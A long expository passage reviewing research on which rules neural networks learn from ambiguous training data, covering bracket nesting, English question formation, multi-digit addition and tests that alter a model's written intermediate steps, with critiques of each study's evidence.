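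One possible reason is that every test string ends at depth 0. A sign-matching head then favours brackets at depth zero or above, drawing attention away from the places where the nesting goes wrong. Flat attention includes those places, and the recipe in *The Transformer Cookbook* shows that it can be enough to check nesting. Li and colleagues leave the cause open. The heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol circuit, because weight decay makes them more common.

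Flattening every head at once also removes whatever the other heads were doing. Flattening one head at a time produced the same pattern, but with smaller effects.

On ordinary strings, the full ablation reduced accuracy by only about half a percent on average. Its effects on ordinary strings and on test strings were only weakly correlated (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match). The researchers suspect that the networks contain backup circuits that can compensate for the damage on ordinary strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If ablating a component changes nothing on ordinary inputs, that is therefore weak evidence that the component is unimportant on other inputs.

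The heads can also change their behaviour. A quarter of those that were sign-matching on ordinary strings acted as negative-depth detectors on the test strings, so a description of a head that is accurate for one set of inputs may be wrong for another.

### Would rejecting everything unfamiliar look the same?

Under the nesting rule, the answer is "false" for all 1,000 test strings. A network that rejected any unfamiliar string would also score 100, so a high score cannot distinguish it from a network that learned the nesting rule. The test lacks a control, such as an unfamiliar string that the nesting rule accepts.

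Such strings are hard to find in this experiment, because the half of the training set labeled true is a random sample of all the properly nested strings at each length. A string of 38 brackets might work, since strings that long hardly ever occur in training. But a network might reject one only because it includes positions that were rarely used in training.

The paper's appendices report no control of this kind, and they make the problem more serious by reporting that the networks tended to label the test strings false early in training. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the false training strings are much more varied than the true ones. It is therefore plausible that these networks tend to reject unfamiliar strings.

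Other observations suggest that rejecting unfamiliar strings is not the full explanation. Few networks settled into high scores straight away. Those that eventually did often got there long after they had mastered the ordinary strings, which suggests that they had learned something new in the meantime. The link with depth-tracking heads would also be surprising if the networks were only rejecting unfamiliar strings. Finally, a network that did this consistently would reject every test string, and only three networks did.

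A partial check of the nesting could also produce high scores. Suppose a network compares the two counts and then checks the depth at only the first three positions and the three just before the last one. This rule labels every training string correctly. Of the 167,960 strings of 20 brackets with equal counts and wrong nesting, it wrongly accepts 12,376. Its score on these strings would be 93 percent, which is higher than most of the two-layer networks achieved.

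More varied test strings could separate these possibilities. In "(()))((())", the depth becomes negative only in the middle, so the partial check accepts the string but the full nesting rule rejects it. To detect a network that rejects anything unfamiliar, the researchers could leave some properly nested strings out of the training set, such as all those more than six levels deep. The nesting rule accepts these strings, but such a network would reject them.

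### Changing the training strings to favour one rule

The rule a network learns also depends on which ambiguous examples it sees. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the mixture of training strings to make one bracket rule more likely than the other. They added only strings on which both rules agree.

Their approach starts from the fact that many small changes to a trained network's weights hardly affect its errors. Some solutions have more of this slack than others, and so take up a larger region of the possible weights. A quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ, measures it, with a low λ meaning plenty of slack. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, then for a large number *N* of training examples

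log(odds of nesting against equal count) ≈ (λ for equal count − λ for nesting) × log *N*

The solution with the lower λ is therefore more probable. The formula describes an idealised statistical learner that takes into account all possible settings of the weights. Wang and Murfet assume that ordinary training favours solutions in a similar way, and they call this a hypothesis with some support.

Training strings affect the slack of each solution differently. If small changes to a nesting network's weights easily make it mislabel a string, adding more strings like it reduces the nesting solution's slack. Wang and Murfet estimated this effect for 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. They then compared the three networks that scored highest on the test strings with the three that scored lowest, and found two kinds of string that affected the two groups very differently.

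"Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Based on the measurements, adding more of these was predicted to make the nesting solution less likely. "Almost equal" strings have counts that differ by exactly two, and their depth is below zero for at least as many steps as it is above zero, as in ")))(()". Adding more of these was predicted to make the equal-count solution less likely. Both rules return false for both kinds of string, so the enlarged sets are still consistent with either rule.

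The researchers generated about 18,000 strings of the first kind and 19,000 of the second. They made two new training sets by putting several copies of each string in place of ordinary false ones. They then trained 100 networks on each set and scored them on strings with equal counts and wrong nesting, where 0 means that a network accepts every string and 1 means that it rejects them all:

| Training set | Mean score of 100 networks |
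|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

As planned, the first change raised λ for the nesting solution and barely changed it for the equal-count solution, and all 100 new networks behaved as the equal-count rule predicts.

The second change also moved the average in the intended direction, but not in the way Wang and Murfet expected. They had aimed to make equal count harder to learn, and expected the change to raise its λ. Instead λ fell for both solutions, and much further for nesting, which in effect made nesting easier to learn. They suggest that their measurements, which describe the effect of very small changes to the data, may not extend to changes this large.

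The test strings are of the same kind as before, so the high scores are just as ambiguous. Training on almost-equal strings adds to the ambiguity because they resemble the test strings: both have equal or nearly equal counts, and in both the depth often drops below zero. A network trained on thousands of almost-equal strings labeled "false" might reject the test strings because of this resemblance, without checking the nesting. A mean of 0.497 also does not imply that half of the networks learned to check nesting, since networks with intermediate scores contribute to the mean.

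### Which auxiliary to move

Some tasks avoid the problem of a default answer because each candidate rule produces a different word. One of them comes from a long debate in linguistics. To turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question, a speaker moves an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do" or "can") to the front. Two rules work for simple statements: move the first auxiliary, or move the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb. They differ when a clause with its own auxiliary comes between the subject and the main verb:

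| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs do bark. | Do the dogs bark? | Do the dogs bark? |
| The dogs that can't swim do bark. | Can't the dogs that swim do bark? | Do the dogs that can't swim bark? |

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences like the second one turned into questions, yet they all learn to move the main auxiliary. He concluded that people are born preferring rules based on sentence structure to rules based on word order.

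McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave neural networks the same incomplete evidence. The networks learned to copy a statement or turn it into a question, depending on a word at the end of the input. In every training question, the first auxiliary was also the main one. During training, statements with a clause after the subject appeared only in the copying task. In the test, the networks had to turn such statements into questions.

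The networks often garbled the rest of the question, so the researchers scored only its first word. In most network designs, over 98 percent of first words were one of the two auxiliaries. This is stronger evidence than a true-or-false answer, because a network that was failing in general could have produced any word in its vocabulary.

The results varied widely with the design of the network. McCoy and colleagues tested several kinds of recurrent network and trained 100 copies of each. The median copy of the best design chose the main auxiliary 78 percent of the time. The three versions of the LSTM, a popular design, did so no more than 5 percent of the time. Part of the difference seems to arise because the LSTM's internal values can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count words and so to follow word order. When the researchers limited those values, one version's rate rose from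 5 to 43 percent.

The results depended on the seed here too. Networks of the same design that differed only in their seeds selected the main auxiliary from 17 to 90 percent of the time.

In a second task, the networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. The training sentences again fitted both rules. All the ordinary recurrent networks made the verb agree with the nearest noun, even the designs that had preferred the main auxiliary in questions. Their success with questions therefore did not come from a general preference for sentence structure, which testing on questions alone would not have shown. Only one design followed the structure in both tasks, and the researchers had built the correct grammatical tree of each sentence into it.

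Li and colleagues' bracket task gives another reason not to generalise from one task. All the LSTMs they trained for comparison scored above 60 percent, closer to the nesting rule than to the equal-count rule. LSTMs, which followed word order in questions, therefore leaned towards the structural rule for brackets.

### How the training sentences decide the rule

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers, like LSTMs, prefer rules based on word order. In 2023 Shikhar Murty and colleagues showed that this preference depended on when training stopped. If training continued long after a transformer had mastered the ordinary sentences, it could switch to a rule based on the main auxiliary.

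Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced much of the remaining variation to the copying task. They kept the training questions the same, changed only the statements that the network had to copy, and trained 50 transformers with different seeds on each version. All the networks handled ordinary questions perfectly. When every copied statement had a clause between the subject and the main verb, the networks strongly favoured the main auxiliary. When no statement had such a clause, none of the 50 networks learned that rule. The researchers argue that the clause separates the subject from its verb, so a network has to track the sentence's structure even to copy it efficiently.

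With a mixture of statements, the seed often determined the outcome. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps of training and measured how much its score changed between tests. Networks whose scores settled finished at either 100 percent or 0, so they had completely adopted one of the two rules. Other networks' scores swung back and forth until the end of training, while their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. Which rule a network of that kind has learned depends on when training stops.

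An intermediate score doesn't necessarily show a moderate preference for one rule. When none of the copied statements had a clause after the subject, the networks chose the main auxiliary about 25 percent of the time. Qin and colleagues regard this as close to random guessing and conclude that the networks had learned neither rule. When just 1 percent of the copied statements had such a clause, the score fell to 0, with the networks consistently moving the first auxiliary.

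The variety of the sentences also mattered. In one series of experiments, Qin and colleagues gave every copied statement a clause after the subject and varied the number of grammatical structures among the statements. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks moved the main auxiliary in sentences built like those they had copied, but did no better than chance when the structure was very different. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably applied the rule to structures they had never seen. A tester who used only familiar structures could mistake a memorised pattern for a general rule.

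The rule a network appears to have learned can depend on the measure of accuracy. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an ordinary transformer appeared to follow word order in question formation by one measure and sentence structure by another.

One network can also contain both rules. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) reports that trained transformers contained subnetworks, parts that can do the task alone, some of which followed word order and others sentence structure. Both kinds coexisted throughout training, although the whole network behaved more like one than the other. When the training data included examples that only the structural rule could explain, the network no longer contained subnetworks that followed different rules. The coexistence makes Li and colleagues' idea of a leftover circuit more plausible, because it shows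 that a rule can survive inside a network without controlling its usual answers.

In a revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues applied their own approach to question formation. They studied 79 transformers that were trained in the same way as Qin and colleagues' networks and differed essentially only in their seeds. Each had six layers and about 19 million weights, and all were perfect on ordinary questions. They searched the first three layers for attention heads that, just before the network began its question, gave more than 20 percent of their attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80 percent of ordinary sentences.

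Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and they were more likely than the others to move the main auxiliary in the test sentences. On the ranking measure used for the bracket networks, the heads scored 0.76. But when the researchers flattened these heads, the networks' average preference for the main auxiliary changed by less than one percentage point, and they still answered ordinary questions perfectly. The heads therefore helped to predict which rule a network had learned, but the networks did not seem to depend on them. Flattening had strengthened the structural rule in the bracket networks with sign-matching heads, but it did not do so here.

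Li and colleagues call these heads main-auxiliary detectors, but that description can't be confirmed from the ordinary sentences, because the main auxiliary is also the first one in all of them. A head that picks it out may be responding to its grammatical role or merely to its position. To find out which, the researchers would have to check where the head attends in a sentence such as "The dogs that can't swim do bark".

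## Arithmetic: longer numbers, rare carries and patterns of error

Full carrying and the neighbour rule are two procedures for adding a pair of numbers. Full carrying is the method children learn at school. It starts from the right, adds the two digits in each column plus any carried 1, and carries a 1 into the next column if the total is ten or more. The neighbour rule is a shortcut that carries a 1 into a column if the two digits in the column to its right add up to ten or more, ignoring any 1 carried into those digits.

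Write *tᵢ* for the sum of the two digits in column *i*, counting from the right, and *cᵢ* for the carry into that column. Both procedures write down the last digit of *tᵢ* + *cᵢ*, but they work out the next carry differently:

- Full carrying: *cᵢ₊₁* = 1 if *tᵢ* + *cᵢ* ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.
- Neighbour rule: *cᵢ₊₁* = 1 if *tᵢ* ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise.

Full carrying and the neighbour rule disagree only when two digits in a column add up to nine and a 1 is carried in from the right. In 445 + 555, the units add up to ten and the other two columns each add up to nine. Full carrying passes the 1 through every column and returns 1000. The neighbour rule adds the 1 to the tens but carries nothing into the hundreds, because 4 + 5 is only 9, and returns 900.

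| Sum | Full carrying | Neighbour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 440 | 440 |
| 147 + 255 | 402 | 302 |
| 445 + 555 | 1000 | 900 |
| 24445 + 35555 | 60000 | 59900 |
| 28888 + 38888 | 67776 | 67776 |

The last sum is a control with carries in the same four columns as the sum above it. Each of those columns produces its own carry (8 + 8 = 16), so both procedures get it right. A network that answers 59900 to the sum above and 67776 to the control has trouble with carries through nines, not with carries in general.

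The procedures disagree on about 9 percent of random three-digit sums, so training on such sums would provide plenty of evidence against the neighbour rule, which could score only about 91 percent on them. Both procedures fit the training data equally well only if no column in it that adds up to nine receives a carried 1. Disagreements become more common as the numbers get longer, reaching about 60 percent of 20-digit sums.

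### What else a failure can mean

Software called a tokenizer splits text into chunks, or tokens, so a language model receives a number as a sequence of tokens rather than as digits in columns. Some tokenizers treat each digit as a token, while others group digits in threes from the left, so that 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Either the tokenizer or the position encoding (the numbers that mark each token's place) can cause a wrong answer unrelated to carrying.

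| Probe | Failure that would count against full carrying | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Longer operands | Missed carries, while carry-free sums of the same length stay correct | Positions that never occurred in training |
| Unequal lengths, such as 48213 + 76 | Missed carries in columns that the network has lined up correctly | Tokens that divide the two numbers at different columns |
| Leading zeros, such as 047 + 025 | An answer other than 72, when other padded sums come out right | Unfamiliar tokens such as "047", or shifted positions |
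| Longest possible carry chains | 59900 for 24445 + 35555, with the control correct | A token boundary in the middle of the chain |
| Swapped operands | One order fails every time and the other succeeds | Random slips, or different token boundaries |
| A digit withheld from one position in training | Errors only when that digit appears there | A position encoding that forces the network to learn each position separately |
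| New symbols for the digits | Correct column sums but missed carries | Letters that merge into tokens, or misread instructions |

### Longer numbers

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers on sums of numbers with up to five digits. All the networks mastered these sums. Those that encoded absolute positions (first symbol, second symbol and so on) got at most 3 percent of six-digit sums right, and none of the longer sums tested. Networks that encoded relative positions, meaning the distance between symbols, did far better. Their best scores were 99.9 percent on ten-digit sums and 98.3 percent on fifteen-digit sums, but only 21 percent on twenty-digit sums.

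To test whether carrying was what made longer numbers hard, the researchers used addition without carries. Each column keeps only its last digit, so 99 and 35 make 24. Networks with absolute positions also failed on longer numbers in this task, though they almost always got the five leftmost digits right. Their failure on long sums in ordinary addition is therefore poor evidence about how they carry.

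Jelassi and colleagues also examined a network with relative positions that got 57 percent of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its errors came on sums with at least three carries, at least two of them consecutive. This is weak evidence of trouble with carry chains, because nearly every random 20-digit sum fits that description. Further carries and longer runs of carries made no difference, which is more informative. The neighbour rule predicts that they should, because a run of two carries has an 18 percent chance of passing through a nine and a run of six has a 63 percent chance.

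*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports the same sudden failure in addition networks, which were almost perfect up to the longest numbers in their training and collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research extended the range but did not remove the collapse. The paper connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 may have been using "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

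Barman and colleagues argue that a network that had learned the rule for addition would get worse gradually, if at all. The carry-free control weakens that argument. A network could have learned a correct rule for each column but be unable to apply it in positions absent from its training data.

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) supports this alternative. Small language models trained on every two-digit sum failed on three-digit sums, even though their training had covered all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, which is everything column addition requires. The models could fail even on familiar small numbers written in a new layout, so an error on 047 + 025 may reflect the layout alone.

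Training on slightly longer numbers can help networks add even longer ones. *NCPU* (2026) describes networks that add binary numbers on a grid of cells. Those trained on numbers of three or more bits got at least 98 percent of the output bits right at every width up to eight, while those trained on two-bit numbers did worse as the numbers grew. The paper suggests, without testing this directly, that three is the threshold because it is the smallest width with a middle column.

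### Carries through nines

A language model writes the leftmost digit of an answer first. To begin 147 + 255 with a 4, it has to anticipate that the units will produce a carry and that the tens will pass it on. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested whether models do something easier and look only one column ahead. The rule it tested differs slightly from the neighbour rule, because it guesses whether to carry when the next column adds up to nine.

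Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that read numbers digit by digit, were tested on five sets of 100 three-digit sums. Both models did well on the first digit of the answer when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds. They struggled when the tens digits added up to nine, whether or not the units produced a carry. Errors on sums without a carry, such as 256 + 142, favour the guessing version, because the plain neighbour rule gets those right.

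Llama-3-8B reads and writes numbers in three-digit tokens, so the researchers gave it six-digit sums. In 111382 + 111634, the hundreds digits add up to nine, so a carry from the tens continues into the thousands, which belong to the other token. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for such sums, but not for sums such as 111721 + 111435, in which the hundreds digits produce the carry themselves. Both carries cross the token boundary, so the boundary alone cannot explain the difference.

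The paper's prediction that a one-column lookahead would get 97.4 percent of first digits right is less convincing. That figure is close to the 97.1 percent that Gemma achieved without a worked example, but the calculation gives equal weight to the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18. In random numbers, one digit pair in ten adds up to nine, so guessing in those cases would give about 95 percent accuracy overall. With one worked example, Gemma reached 98.0 percent, so it must have got at least four-fifths of those cases right and often had some information from beyond the next column.

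The lookahead rule also predicts more errors with more operands. When four numbers are added, the carry can be as large as 3, and the next column more often isn't enough to determine it. Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted when operands were added, although with eight or more it was lower than the rule predicts.

### Swapped operands and withheld digits

Full carrying and the neighbour rule both depend only on the column sums, so each gives the same answer to 76 + 48213 as to 48213 + 76. Swapping the numbers therefore can't show which of the two a network learned, but if its answers consistently differed between the two orders, that would be evidence against both.

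In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 50,000 pairs of numbers in both orders. In up to 20 percent of pairs, a model was right in one order and wrong in the other. They take this as evidence that the models match patterns rather than apply a rule. But random errors would produce a similar result. If a model gets 83 percent of sums right and its errors on the two orders are independent, it will be right on *A* + *B* and wrong on *B* + *A* for 0.83 × 0.17, or 14 percent, of pairs. Qwen2.5-7B, which was 83 percent accurate, did this on 15 percent.

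Repeated attempts are more informative. The larger Qwen2.5-72B met the paper's criterion for an order failure in at least five of ten attempts on 812 pairs, but in all ten on only 25. Failures in all ten attempts are hard to explain as slips, but they are very rare.

When operands differ in length, a model must also line up the columns. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) found that the small model Gemma-2-2b used different components depending on which operand was longer. An earlier study of the same model, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), concluded that it had not learned a general rule for adding. Different components may not mean different algorithms, though, since a model might line up the digits in two ways and then add them in the same way.

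A small model in *Assign and Add* (2026) passed a version of the swap test. It learned sums with variables, such as 14 + *b* with *b* = 17, and was then tested on *b* + 14, an order missing from its training. It answered correctly 99.6 percent of the time.

Withholding a digit from one column during training tests whether a network applies the same rule in every column. For example, the training numbers might never have a 5 in the tens place but often have one elsewhere. A network with a single rule for all columns should still add numbers with a 5 in the tens place correctly, while one that learned each column separately would have no examples of that case to learn from. Nayoung Lee and colleagues tried this in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023). Their networks got most sums with the withheld digit right, but were less accurate on them than on other sums, so they had shared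 some of what they learned between columns, but not all.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000 and write the units digit first, an order that suits full carrying. The networks nevertheless learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. When the researchers stopped penalising errors in the thousands digit, the networks never learned the other three digits, and the error rates for those digits stayed near the 90 percent expected from guessing. Under full carrying, the lower digits do not depend on the higher ones, so the networks evidently did not learn by discovering that method. The experiment does not show which method a fully trained network uses.

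The same paper uses three shifted test sets from other tasks to show what happens when partial skills compete:

- In number comparison, the test pairs differed in a single digit. Networks learned to compare the thousands digits, then temporarily got worse at it while learning to answer "equal" when digits match.
- In sorting, networks sometimes built new numbers from pieces of the inputs, such as 6582 and 6689 from 6589 and 6682. This happened in 6.6 percent of cases when the second and last digits pointed to opposite orders, as in that pair, and in 3.6 percent when they agreed.
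- In school word problems, the researchers added one to six clauses, each with another quantity to include. All ten language models they tested became less accurate, often because they left out a quantity or counted it twice.

### New symbols for the digits

A fully general addition procedure should still work when letters stand for the digits. Yan and colleagues replaced 0 with u, 1 with d and so on, and gave models a prompt with the complete addition table in letters, instructions for carrying and two worked examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8 to 7.5 percent, and GPT-4o's from 93.4 to 9.6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, fell from 99.2 to 56.0 percent.

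These results show that the models could not do the new task, but they reveal little about how the models add ordinary numbers. A pocket calculator, for example, carries correctly but cannot add letters. The task also requires a model to look up every column in the table and to line up strings such as "dcce", which a tokenizer may split unevenly. The researchers used a second language model to grade the working, and it judged most of the column additions wrong, so the final answers are weak evidence about carrying.

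A symbol's familiar meaning can also interfere with addition. Qwen2.5-7B got 1.3 percent of one- to three-digit sums right when ordinary digits stood for other digits, compared with 55.4 percent when letters stood for the digits.

*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) studied this interference with words. In one of its codes, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stands for 34825 + 6071 =. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always treated the input as addition. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered the question about France or gave confused responses. A model that replies "Paris" did not treat the input as addition, so its answer is not evidence for or against any adding procedure.

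### Patterns of error

The exact digits of a wrong answer can identify a faulty procedure, as they did for the schoolchildren in Brown and Burton's studies. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on addition with numbers of seven to nine digits, which the model's tokenizer grouped in threes from the left. When the answer was longer than both operands, as in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, accuracy fell to about 8 percent. In almost all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

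The errors in the fourth digit were of all sizes, whereas a missed carry would make a digit wrong by exactly one. Accuracy also did not depend on how many carries a sum required. When the researchers inserted commas, as in 8,302,080, the tokens lined up with the columns, the pattern disappeared, and overall accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, but separators that kept the original grouping did not help. Singh and Strouse see the regularity of the errors as a sign that the model uses some underlying algorithm rather than loosely matching remembered sums. If so, the algorithm's weak point is alignment, and neither of the two candidate adders accounts for this.

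In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked larger models for just the answers to sums of up to 100 digits and classified their errors. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one operand sideways before adding. In a close carry error, it carries when a column totals 9 or fails to carry when the total is 10. The two types account for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

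Misalignment again seems to come from tokenization. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes, and the model was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. This also weakens an argument by Yan and colleagues, who count any rise in accuracy with length against a model, because uneven tokens can cause such a rise however the model handles carries.

Close carry errors might look like the neighbour rule at work, but the category combines cases that the rule treats differently:

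| Sum of the two digits | Carry in | Total | Correct carry out | Neighbour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The neighbour rule fails only in the third case, whereas a model that estimated each column's total imprecisely could fail in all four. Counting the errors in each case would distinguish the two explanations.

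Bie and colleagues find that errors on borderline carries mostly behave as if they were independent. If each column with a borderline carry goes wrong with probability *p*, a sum with *n* such columns comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 of these columns, so an error rate of 1 percent per column would make 17 percent of sums wrong. Occasional errors of this kind suggest that a model usually gets borderline carries right, whereas the neighbour rule would miss every carry through a nine.

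A model may also change its procedure with length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a single formula to accuracy at different lengths. The formula fitted DeepSeek and Gemini Flash but not Gemini Pro. When the researchers instructed all three models to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed series of steps, it fitted Gemini Pro too. One explanation is that Gemini Pro had been using different methods for different lengths. If so, a test at one length may not identify the method used at another.

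### Carrying, heuristics or symbols

Researchers disagree about how large language models add when they don't write out their working. Some find signs of a carrying procedure. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yao Yan (2025) studied Llama-3-8B using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal numbers. Early layers contained information about the layout of the sum, middle layers about the column sums and carries, and later layers about the digits of the answer.

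This order resembles the school method, but the neighbour rule also calculates column sums and carries. To tell the two apart, a probe would have to show whether the internal carry signal is correct when a column adds up to nine and receives a 1. Even a successful probe doesn't establish that the network uses the information the probe finds. In Mistral and Gemma, Baeumel and colleagues found that probes could barely read the units digit of the answer while the model was writing the hundreds digit, which suggests that those models were not working out the whole sum in advance.

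Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which several flawed mechanisms each make some answers more likely and the correct answer gets the most support overall. For 120 + 43, one mechanism might boost answers between 155 and 165 and another those ending in 3, and only 163 fits both. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar split, with one mechanism for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit.

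*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that the same small set of neurons supports calculation in symbols, word problems and computer code. When a model succeeded in one format and failed in another, restoring those neurons' activity usually corrected the answer.

The heuristics account is limited mainly in scope. Bie and colleagues point out that Nikankin and colleagues mostly studied Llama models and answers short enough to fit in a single token. Overlapping heuristics can pick out one three-digit number, but they do not obviously explain how a model produces 50 correct digits in a row.

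Chunyuan Deng and colleagues (2024) take a third position, which Baeumel and colleagues summarise as the claim that models recognise patterns of symbols rather than calculate with numbers. The collapse when letters replace digits fits this view, but it could also have the other causes described above. Recognising symbol patterns is also hard to distinguish from carrying, because school addition is itself a mapping between symbols. The mapping has 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry, and a child can follow it without thinking about quantities.

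A network can also contain more than one mechanism. The small models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) learned four-digit addition from data that included some wrong answers. They memorised the wrong answers, but their general mechanism for adding remained active even when the output was a memorised error. The memorised answers depended on "outlier heuristics" in the later layers. In such a network, ordinary sums are evidence only for the general mechanism, so the exceptions are also needed to identify the heuristics.

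### How well current models add

Most of the failures above come from small experimental networks or from models that companies have since replaced. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested recent models in October 2026 on 220 problems: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five models with downloadable weights scored between 149 and 199, mostly because they ran out of tokens.

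Given these scores, a tester now needs very long sums, or a ban on written steps, to collect enough errors to study. The scores do not show how the models add, especially since the models could write out their working.

Mohsenvand also built an adder whose procedure is known in advance. Ordinary software lays out the sum and passes it to a small trained model one column at a time. The model receives two cells, each blank or a digit, and a carry, and returns a digit and the next carry. That makes 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs, and the model was correct on all of them. A proof checked in the language Lean shows that a system whose model meets this condition is exact for numbers of any length, provided that the surrounding software works correctly. Random long sums would have been a less complete check, since nine sums of up to 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 inputs.

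The proof works because the model receives only the current column as input. A second proof shows that no finite set of tests would be enough if the model also received its earlier steps, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning.

Very small adders without such a design can also be checked on every input. *NCPU* reports 13 trained four-bit adders. Eleven were correct on all 256 input pairs, and the other two each failed on one pair. A test on a few dozen random pairs would probably have missed both faults.

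## Corrupting the intermediate steps of a procedure

A language model that writes out its working generates each token from the question and everything written so far. Nothing in that text marks which tokens the model produced itself, so a tester can interrupt the model, change a number in the working and let it continue. Correct working never contains a false step, so the altered text is an out-of-specification input even when the question is ordinary. Two candidate algorithms that produce identical working on every question may continue differently after a false step.

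Keeping the question ordinary also avoids the unfamiliar positions and symbols that make errors on very long numbers hard to interpret.

### Counting from a false number

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used false steps to test small transformers that had learned to count. The prompt gives a first and a last number, and the network writes every whole number from one to the other, followed by an end marker. The researchers suspected that the networks follow this procedure:

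1. If there is no output yet, write the first number.
2. If the latest number equals the last number in the prompt, write the end marker.
3. Otherwise, add one to the latest number.

Other procedures give the same output on every correct count. One works out each number from its position, so that the third number in a count from 3 is always 5. Another adds one each time but stops at any number that equals or exceeds the last one. Suppose the prompt asks for a count from 3 to 7, and the tester supplies the beginning of the output:

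| Procedure | After 3, 4 | After 3, 4, 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Add one, stop at exactly 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Go by position | 5 | 6 |
| Add one, stop at 7 or above | 5 | end marker |

Zhou and colleagues gave the networks random sequences of numbers in place of correct counts and looked at what each network predicted at every position. They checked that the network began with the first number in the prompt, wrote the end marker after the last number, added one to any other number, and did not write the end marker too early. They tested one network for each maximum length of count used in training, choosing networks that handled long counts well.

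All the networks were almost perfect at starting and at adding one, even in sequences longer than any in their training, so they could not have been relying on position. They were less reliable at stopping. Networks trained only on shorter counts sometimes continued past the last number in a long sequence, and they sometimes stopped in the wrong place even at lengths they had seen in training. Networks trained on longer counts stopped more reliably.

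A network can count almost perfectly and still stop unreliably because a random sequence has few places where it should stop. If each of the 155 numbers these networks used is equally likely at each position, a network that stops wrongly at only 1 percent of the other positions makes about three wrong stops for every two right ones.

Zhou and colleagues think that stopping too early also explains why some networks fail on ordinary long counts. The rule "stop at 7 or above" can't cause those failures, because it never ends a correct count early. A network that used output length as a cue for stopping would fail this way. Comparing early stops after numbers above the count's final number with those after numbers below it would help show which rule a network uses on random sequences.

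### A false number in written multiplication

To multiply 23 by 14 on paper, a person works out 4 × 23 = 92 and 10 × 23 = 230, then adds these partial products to get 322. If a tester replaces 92 with 93, a model that adds up its written partial products outputs 323, while a model that computes the answer separately still outputs 322.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced a test in 2023 that plants mistakes in a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before the answer, to see whether the answer depends on them. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues applied the idea to about 3,000 products of two-digit numbers. They told each model to follow a fixed layout for long multiplication, in which a line such as "92 (4 × 23)" shows where each partial product comes from.

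For each problem, they ran two tests. They changed the first partial product by a random amount between 1 and 9, up or down, and had the model write the sum again. Then they restored it and changed the second one. If the new sum exactly matched the altered numbers in either test, they classified the model as using its intermediate steps on that problem, and otherwise as recalling the answer directly.

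| Result, as a percentage of problems | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| The sum followed an altered partial product | 66.3 | 45.6 |
| The original working added up, but the sum did not follow an alteration | 23.6 | 40.3 |
| The original answer was correct | 76.3 | 80.5 |

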